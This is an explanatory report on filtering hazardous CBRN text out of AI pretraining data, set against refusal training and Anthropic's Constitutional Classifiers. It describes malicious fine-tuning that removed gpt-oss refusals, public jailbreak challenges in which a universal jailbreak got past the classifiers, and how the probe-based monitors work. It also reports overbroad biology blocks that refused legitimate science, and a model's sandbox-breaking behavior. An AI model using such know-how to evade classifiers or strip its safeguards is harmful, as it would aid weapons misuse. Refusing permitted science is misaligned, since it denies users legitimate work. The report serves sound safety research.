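At the selected threshold, the filter didn't significantly reduce any of the harmless abilities, although mathematics results improved at some thresholds and worsened at others. This is encouraging because the chemistry and biology questions are the closest to the material removed. But Chen and colleagues describe their models only as "medium" in size and don't say what share of documents the filter removed.

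Anthropic's researchers also did not test tampering, either by fine-tuning the filtered models on harmful text or by putting harmful examples in the prompt. They recommend such tests, citing O'Brien and colleagues. The experiment is therefore evidence only about what filtering does to a model's initial knowledge.

### Claude Opus 4

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment and don't mention using the filter in a model Anthropic released. An obvious candidate would have been Claude Opus 4, which came out three months earlier and was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy requires these stricter safeguards for models that can give people with basic scientific training significant help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out.

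In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, Anthropic says briefly that it used several methods to clean and filter the training data, "including deduplication and classification". A classifier might have looked for CBRN content, or it might only have removed spam and low-quality pages. Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 safeguards lists measures against misuse of the deployed model, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users. Pretraining filtering is not on the list, but the list concerns deployment, so Anthropic might have left out something it did during training. On this evidence, Opus 4 can't be used to judge whether filtering works.

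The Opus 4 evaluations do show a limit to what any WMDP score can establish. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. On 33 knowledge questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model. Anthropic considers this scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Even so, the model had become considerably more useful for planning with no visible gain on a test of facts. A filter that lowers scores on such a test might do little to reduce the help a model gives over two days of work.

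### OpenAI's filters, from GPT-4o to gpt-oss

OpenAI had built CBRN filters before any of the August 2025 results appeared. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reused the filters from GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, to remove harmful content from the new models' pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

OpenAI's reuse of the filter is notable because gpt-oss is an open-weight release, so anyone can modify the models. The company also trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of filtering were more likely to survive tampering.

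OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). This was cruder than the CBRN filter, which selects documents by their content, because halving a dataset removes a paper on plant genetics as readily as one on dangerous viruses. Neither the model card nor the paper explains how the CBRN filter works or how much it removed.

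These models are far larger than the ones EleutherAI trained for the outside study. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for any one token. It learned from trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Its training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, compared with roughly 15,000 for one of EleutherAI's runs.

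### What the comparison with o4-mini tested

OpenAI's researchers tested whether halving the biology data had reduced gpt-oss-120b's knowledge of biology by comparing it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The two models perform about equally on general tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition), so if halving had reduced gpt-oss-120b's knowledge of biology, o4-mini should have done better on biology tests.

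The researchers trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data mixture as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models then scored similarly on biology too. Wallace and colleagues concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

The comparison can't establish that conclusion, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in more than the halved biology data. A similar score could mean that halving the data had no effect, or that it did gpt-oss some harm and another advantage made up for it. A proper test would need a second gpt-oss, trained in the same way on the full biology data.

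The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the CBRN filter. The researchers don't say whether OpenAI had also used that filter on o4-mini's data. If it had, the comparison can't show the filter's effect, because both models' data went through it. If it hadn't, the result combines the effects of the filter, the halving, and every other difference between the models.

There is also a simple reason to expect little effect from halving. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, all ten will disappear only once in 1,024 cases, because $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. A filter that catches 98% of the relevant documents, as the outside researchers' blocklist did with scientific papers, would remove all ten in about 82% of cases, because $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. This calculation is idealised because it assumes that each document is dropped or kept independently.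 A model also learns less from five mentions of a fact than from ten, so halving should have some effect on rare facts. But most facts would remain somewhere in the data, and a large model trained for a long time may need only a few mentions.

Wallace and colleagues also drew a more reassuring inference, that if gpt-oss lost little from the halving, an attacker may gain little quickly by training it on more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology but much weaker for the documents that OpenAI's CBRN filter removed because they were hazardous. The researchers list adding those documents back as something that could improve an attacker's results, but they didn't try it.

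### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it by fine-tuning the model with its own training software. Its researchers called this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker would have technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

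Their main tool was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. One stage rewarded compliance with harmful requests and brought refusals close to zero. OpenAI found that such training could leave general ability intact. For biology, a further stage trained the model to search the web while it worked on specialist questions and laboratory problems. The training material included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark that outside researchers had written to measure dangerous knowledge.

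OpenAI compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b with o3, its closed model, on four biology tests. gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that experts seldom write down, and did worse on the other three. o3 was a useful comparison because OpenAI had rated it below "High" on its internal scale, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even after malicious training, gpt-oss-120b fell short of High.

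To estimate how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, the researchers compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored higher, but on most tests at least one of the existing models scored at or near its level. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated their worst-case risk and overstated the danger gpt-oss added.

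Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the web browser. This matters for filtering because neither requires an attacker to put missing knowledge back into the weights. A model that can look up a fact depends less on having learned it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models the relevant abstracts.

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity, and the browser gave almost no help there. The original model had never refused the tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. The trained model did not browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early, so filtering out text about hacking would probably not have changed the results.

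The biology attack has two weaknesses as a test of the CBRN filter. First, it used reinforcement learning, which mainly improves how a model uses what it already knows, whereas the outside researchers had attacked their filtered models by training them on thousands of papers about the missing subject. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, so further pretraining might do more than their method. Second, they had no unfiltered gpt-oss to attack in the same way, so it is unclear whether the filter contributed to the modest scores.

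### What SecureBio and METR checked

OpenAI asked SecureBio, which had helped write WMDP, to test the maliciously trained model. Four of its tests covered work with particular pathogens, general laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

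OpenAI reports a less favorable result in its model card. SecureBio found gpt-oss to be below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both accounts can be true, because SecureBio also set longer design tasks and probed the model by hand, and gpt-oss may have fallen behind on those.

Matching o3 is only somewhat reassuring, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, so the judgement that a model is below High may have depended heavily on that skill. The maliciously trained gpt-oss also fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, even after OpenAI had added training data aimed at that weakness.

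METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the attack method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and counts eight of those as implemented, though it says OpenAI's model card indicates nine. In response to the recommendations, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models on it, and built a new test from protocols that the model could not have found online.

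According to METR, OpenAI fully addressed five of METR's six most urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain why it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but can't check them against the thresholds.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, which would almost certainly have excluded pretraining an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned the pretraining filter.

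METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Without intending harm, such a company might restore much of what a filter had removed, because it would have good data and a legitimate reason to use it.

### The three results side by side

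| | Model size | What the developers removed | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute, strong filter | 6.9 billion weights | Every document with two or more terms from a biology blocklist, 8.42% of the main corpus | WMDP biology, compared with a matched unfiltered model | 52.8% → 39.9% on all questions; 36.3% → 24.4% on the fill-in test |
| Anthropic | "Medium", no figure published | Documents that a CBRN classifier scored above a threshold; share not published | WMDP, compared with a matched unfiltered model | 33.7% → 30.8% |
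| OpenAI, CBRN filter | 116.8 billion weights, 5.1 billion active | Documents caught by the filters from GPT-4o; share not published | None that isolates the filter | Unknown |
| OpenAI, halving | As above | About half of several biology datasets | Biology tests, compared with o4-mini | About equal |

Anthropic's result is closer to EleutherAI's when measured as the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that filtering removed. On all the WMDP biology questions, EleutherAI's strong filter removed 12.9 of 27.8 points above chance, or 46%. Anthropic's filter removed 33% of its model's above-chance score. The difference in points is much larger because EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored about three times as far above chance. On the fill-in test, however, EleutherAI's strong filter removed the entire above-chance score. If Anthropic's questions were more like that test, its filter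 was much less effective than EleutherAI's.

Part of the remaining gap may come from O'Brien and colleagues' filter matching the benchmark more closely. They built their blocklist from the papers behind the WMDP questions, whereas Anthropic's classifier worked from a general description of harmful CBRN content. Anthropic used WMDP to compare classifiers but, as far as its researchers report, did not use it to train the one it chose.

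The two companies may also have filtered for different levels of hazard. A classifier designed to detect weapons information might rightly keep much expert virology, and the model could still answer WMDP questions about it. The small drop in Anthropic's scores would then understate how much dangerous text the filter removed. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing what it discarded.

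OpenAI's finding differs from the other two for more basic reasons. OpenAI only thinned out its biology data, and there was no matched model for comparison. EleutherAI and Anthropic mostly measured whether a model could pick out the right fact, while several of OpenAI's biology tests ask a model to work out what went wrong in an experiment. A strong reasoning model might solve such problems using the general biology that remained in its training data.

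Scale could also explain some of the disagreement, but no two of these experiments differ only in scale, so they can't show how much it matters.

OpenAI could test the effect of its filtering by training a second copy of gpt-oss-20b on unfiltered data and comparing the two. This smaller model needed almost ten times less computing than gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning the released model on the documents that the CBRN filter removed, then measuring how much it improved, would take even less. Outside researchers can download gpt-oss and attack it with public papers, but only OpenAI has the list of removed documents.

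## Why do developers of closed models rely on refusals and classifiers?

Anthropic's filtering experiment of August 2025 gave mildly encouraging results, but by early 2026 the company had decided not to use filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why in a post on X. By his account, Anthropic tested filtering and set it aside, which is the fourth level of uptake. But the post is short, contains no figures, and describes work that outsiders can't inspect.

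Wei said filtering has an advantage that other safety methods rarely offer. If a model knows little about a dangerous subject, its developer doesn't have to worry about people jailbreaking it or stealing its weights. But he rejected it for four reasons. Removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and doing better would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Models also increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they learned in training matters less. Finally, he thought that Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to screen conversations, already gave strong protection and were easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks.

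He limited the conclusion to this kind of misuse. He would not rule out filtering for subjects with little dual-use content, or for papers on AI control, which is research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check.

### What Anthropic found and what it expected

Wei reported a result about narrow filtering that roughly fits the experiment Anthropic had published, in which filtering lowered a model's WMDP score by about three points, but he doesn't say whether he meant that experiment or a later one. He also wrote about the models' capabilities in these fields, which could include much more than answering multiple-choice questions.

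Removing only the most specific text might do little because models can work out a good deal from general science. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, without specialised biology models. Their written reasoning suggests that they combine mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology to do it. Deleting the papers on one narrow subject would probably not remove such an ability. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI tested protein design rather than weapons work and had no filtered model for comparison.

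O'Brien and colleagues' results don't contradict Wei on narrow filtering, because their filter was broad. But the results count against his second reason, because the filter kept out most of the targeted biology with little loss of general knowledge.

Wei reported mixed results from broader filtering. His claim that success "likely would have required" removing "a very broad set" of knowledge is a prediction, and he said that more research might have led to more progress. The outside study can't show whether the claim holds for large models, or for virology, which it didn't score separately. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which describes a finer-grained method, reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

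Wei's argument about tools is also mostly a prediction. He wrote that Anthropic expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research. He added that the company had tried to filter "this kind of data as well" but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. It is unclear from the post whether he meant examples of models doing research or the material they find when they search.

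The outside evidence mostly supports him. In a study led by Kyle O'Brien, filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. O'Brien has since become more worried about this. In 2025 he argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person could use the tool directly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts, he called that a mistake and blamed it on thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He can already program, but he says he gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the right papers might gain in the same way from an agent that can read and apply them.

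One participant in the discussion of Wei's post went further, arguing that a model with web access could find the dangerous knowledge even if a filter worked perfectly. The developer would therefore need some way to stop the model from using that knowledge, such as alignment training or monitoring, and a good enough safeguard of that sort would make the filter unnecessary.

The argument is sound only if the monitoring almost never fails, and every published test of monitoring has found some failures. It also assumes that the developer still controls the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without monitoring, but would have to supply whatever the filter had kept out. That would be easy if the knowledge were in a published paper, but harder if it were scattered over hundreds of documents.

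### The questions O'Brien wanted answered

O'Brien replied to Wei in early 2026, speaking for himself and not for EleutherAI or the UK institute. He welcomed the account and expected simple filters to struggle with precision, but thought the field needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked how much dangerous ability and related dual-use knowledge Anthropic's filters had removed, compared with an unfiltered model, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages.

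O'Brien's team found that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. O'Brien called this a subtle but important choice. If Anthropic only deleted documents, or didn't train its models further on safe biology, some of the damage Wei described may have come from its method rather than from filtering itself.

He also asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style tests such as WMDP or longer, expert-written tasks in which a model acts as an agent. A filter might pass one kind of test and fail the other. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 included the longer kind. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model has to develop and implement new methods for computational biology, and one by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can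 complete alone. A model could do poorly on questions about particular viruses and still do well on such tasks.

O'Brien's last question was whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei wrote that the company "found" small effects and "tried" other filters, so it evidently ran some experiments, but he didn't describe the models or the scale.

Another participant claimed, without giving a source, that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The model did not end up clearly below it, the participant said, and Anthropic concluded that keeping stronger models under the threshold would mean removing too much biology and chemistry. If this is accurate, Anthropic was asking much more of filtering than the outside researchers had. They wanted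 a model that scored near chance on a test and was slow to relearn the removed knowledge, whereas Anthropic wanted a frontier model that would be of little help to a novice even with search tools.

Anthropic could answer most of O'Brien's questions by publishing an experiment with matched models. One participant estimated that a training run about the size of EleutherAI's costs roughly $20,000, although the price rises in proportion to model size and the amount of text. EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but O'Brien said they lacked the computing power. He hoped they could begin in 2026, perhaps in the second half.

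### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Wei's reason about classifiers has the most published evidence of the four. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the first version of its classifiers. Its researchers wrote a constitution listing the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write large numbers of example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated some of these and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the results, one to screen what users type and one to screen the model's answers. To reduce false alarms, they also trained the classifiers on harmless questions written by a contractor.

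If attackers find a new approach, the company can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. To correct a pretraining filter, a developer would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training, or at least train the model further on the text that the filter wrongly removed.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the second generation of Anthropic's system. More testing had shown that attackers could exploit the separate screening of questions and answers, so the researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

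They made up for the added computation by screening in two stages. A first check that uses little computation covers every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can raise more false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself. OpenAI has described a similar arrangement, in which a lightweight filter detects the subject and a classifier that needs more computation runs only when needed.

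In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reads the activations that the main model computes anyway as it writes. Zou and colleagues had tried a similar monitor in 2024, as an alternative to circuit breaking. For each token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of the model's activations at that token, taken from all its layers. The weights $w$ and the number $b$ are what the probe learns in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The researchers average the raw score $w \cdot \psi_t + b$ over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. When the probe does find a conversation suspicious, a separate classifier, made from a small Claude model, scores it too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

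$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic's researchers found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. Together they outperformed a pair of separate classifiers and used much less compute.

### How well the classifiers hold up

Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and took too much computing power to be practical.

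The researchers then tested an improved version on 10,000 artificially generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few for the researchers to rule out chance.

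Anthropic ran a harder test in February 2025, a week-long public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days before four people got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the challenge didn't test how quickly it could repair a weakness, which was part of Wei's argument.

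For the second generation, Anthropic's researchers compared four designs. The table shows how much computation each design used as a percentage of the previous generation's, how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts, and what percentage of real user traffic it flagged.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
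| Question and answer screened together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is large and plausible. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater security is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, and the top of that range is higher than the previous generation's measured rate. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two separate classifiers, using substantial effort and automated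 tools.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase from 2025 that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. In their later comparison, the previous generation flagged 0.073% of traffic and the final design flagged 0.050%, a drop of about a third. The designs in the middle two rows of the table flagged less than the final one.

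Some jailbreaks that evade the classifiers also make the model worse at science, so they may help an attacker less than their success rates suggest. Under some of these attacks, Claude's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by attack, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that impair the model less.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, though outsiders did much of the attacking. None of the tests included a filtered model, so they can't show whether classifiers protect better than removal would. The tests show that classifiers stop most attacks with only small drawbacks. A company running a closed model can also observe and improve that protection after release. These are good reasons to prefer classifiers if a developer can use only one safeguard, but it could use both. Wei's case against adding a filter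 therefore depends mainly on how much useful science the filter would remove.

### One model for the public, another for registered scientists

To reduce that loss, O'Brien suggested that a company could pretrain one model on filtered data and split it into two versions before the final stages of training. He reasoned that relatively few scientists need the most sensitive biology, while the danger of misuse may come mostly from the general public. The general version, for more than 99% of users, would go through ordinary fine-tuning and might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The company would train the other version further on the documents that the filter had removed and on other sensitive material. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

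Under the split that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, the company would start with the full model and use unlearning to remove knowledge from the public's copy. Under O'Brien's plan, the company would instead start with a model that lacks the knowledge and add it for a small group of users.

Li and colleagues' plan is cheaper because RMU edits a finished model. But judging by the attacks on unlearning, the public model would probably still contain much of the knowledge. Under O'Brien's plan, the public model would never have learned most of it, but the company would have to pay for extra training and then fine-tune and test two models with different knowledge.

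O'Brien's plan relies on filtered models being able to learn the missing subject when given enough of the right text. That ability is the main weakness of filtering for open-weight models, because attackers can supply the text. For this plan it would be an advantage, but the specialist version might not catch up completely, since the models in O'Brien's study did not. A company would have far more data and computing power, and might close the gap.

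The split also assumes that a company can tell safe scientists from dangerous ones. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). Training and a laboratory make someone more able to misuse a model, so the company would have to check more than expertise when it registers users. It would still need to monitor what they do, and would probably want classifiers on the specialist version too.

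### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide access

By the second half of 2026, both companies were selling a general version and a restricted one, and they had created the two without removing knowledge from either.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but is somewhat uncertain. It reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, and gave it the same expanded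 biological safeguards as Fable.

These safeguards have also kept the public from getting help with a lot of legitimate biology. When Fable 5 came out in June, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made the system switch to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

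Version 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 40% fewer biology blocks than in 5.1. If 5.1 had kept the August settings, the two cuts together would leave about 9% of the original number of blocks. The classifiers still block most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5, and researchers who need the full model must apply to a verification programme.

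Wei had objected that broad filtering would make models less useful for science. Broad classifiers have much the same effect for an unregistered virologist using Fable. But Anthropic can adjust classifiers after release, as it did about two months after Fable 5 came out, and the same model remains fully useful to vetted scientists. Outsiders would have to test Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

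OpenAI's arrangement shows even more clearly that the knowledge is still in the public model. GPT-Rosalind is its model for biology and drug development, available only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's report on the October release of GPT-Rosalind-6, *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. The company added no training data and did no further fine-tuning. It changed which questions the model refuses and who may use it. Since the weights are identical, the difference in refusals must come from something outside them, such as the model's instructions or external screening.

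OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 on knowledge relevant to biological risk. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as wrong, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, a 15-point difference between two versions of one set of weights. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide what a model can do. On that measure GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

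An organisation that wants access to GPT-Rosalind-6 has to show that it has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, and controls over who can use it. Government bodies apply separately and may use it only for approved purposes such as biodefence. OpenAI had already opened an earlier version to vetted developers and US government partners in May, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers trust-based access separately from model behaviour and system safeguards.

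The companies treat cybersecurity in a similar way. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company says this calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers block Fable from tasks such as writing exploits.

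The table compares the two proposals with the two products. The last column describes what would happen if someone stole the weights of the public version.

| Arrangement | Public version | Version for vetted users | After theft of the public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Full model after unlearning | Full model | Brief fine-tuning probably restores much of the knowledge |
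| O'Brien's proposal, 2026 | Model trained on filtered data | Same model, trained further on the removed data | The thief has to teach or supply the missing knowledge |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Full model with stricter classifiers | Same model with looser safeguards | The thief has the full model without the classifiers |
| OpenAI's Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 | Full model with more refusals | Same weights with fewer refusals | The thief has the full model and can remove its refusals |

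Either company may be filtering the most dangerous documents out of the training data for both of its versions, including the "full model", as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But filtering both versions can't explain the difference between them, and it evidently leaves enough biology knowledge in the weights for both companies to want strict safeguards.

Outsiders have little chance of learning how much filtering closed-model developers do. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, said of the large companies that "they could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

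Anthropic has continued to work on its pretraining data for another purpose. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the work includes strengthening the pretraining data to make the model better aligned, a use close to the one Wei had left open. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Wei had conceded that filtering has an advantage against theft, a risk that classifiers do nothing to reduce.

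## Can newer methods remove knowledge more precisely?

Wei's main objection was that a filter broad enough to work would also remove biology and chemistry that scientists need. How much it would remove depends partly on how precisely a developer can target the hazardous material. The filters of 2025 judged whole documents, so a few hazardous paragraphs could lead a filter to remove an entire article from the training data. Researchers have also tried filtering single tokens, confining a subject to a part of the network that they can delete, and training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs.

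### Filtering single tokens

Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, wrote *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* with Alec Radford, an independent researcher who had earlier led the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI. Rathi had support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and from Anthropic's fellowship programme. GPT-2 partly inspired their work. OpenAI had trained it on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from the few that quoted a phrase or two of the language.

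A document filter can't remove a passing phrase without discarding the text around it, which is a problem if models can learn from such phrases. Rathi and Radford measured this problem in a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so a document filter would have discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text.

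They removed medical knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Small models learn some medicine, and there are good tests of it. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the models were supposed to keep, so the amount of biology knowledge they lose indicates how precise a filter is.

To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described each feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and picked out the medical ones. The researchers dropped features with poor descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. They then labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features,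 and repeated this outwards, so that the labels would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used labelled samples to train a much smaller classifier. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the words on either side can show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues had adapted for their filter. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors.

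Training can then leave out the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. Removal ignores the prediction too, but also replaces the token with a blank marker so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

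Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When a token filter and a document filter reduced medical knowledge equally, the token filter reduced biology knowledge less. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions after filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced these models' biology knowledge and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also named food but listed the wrong bacteria, and a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

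The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know, since filtering out toxic text had made some models harder to control. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining ordinary questions any more often. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognising toxicity. But small token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach one to refuse one branch of the removed subject and discuss another.

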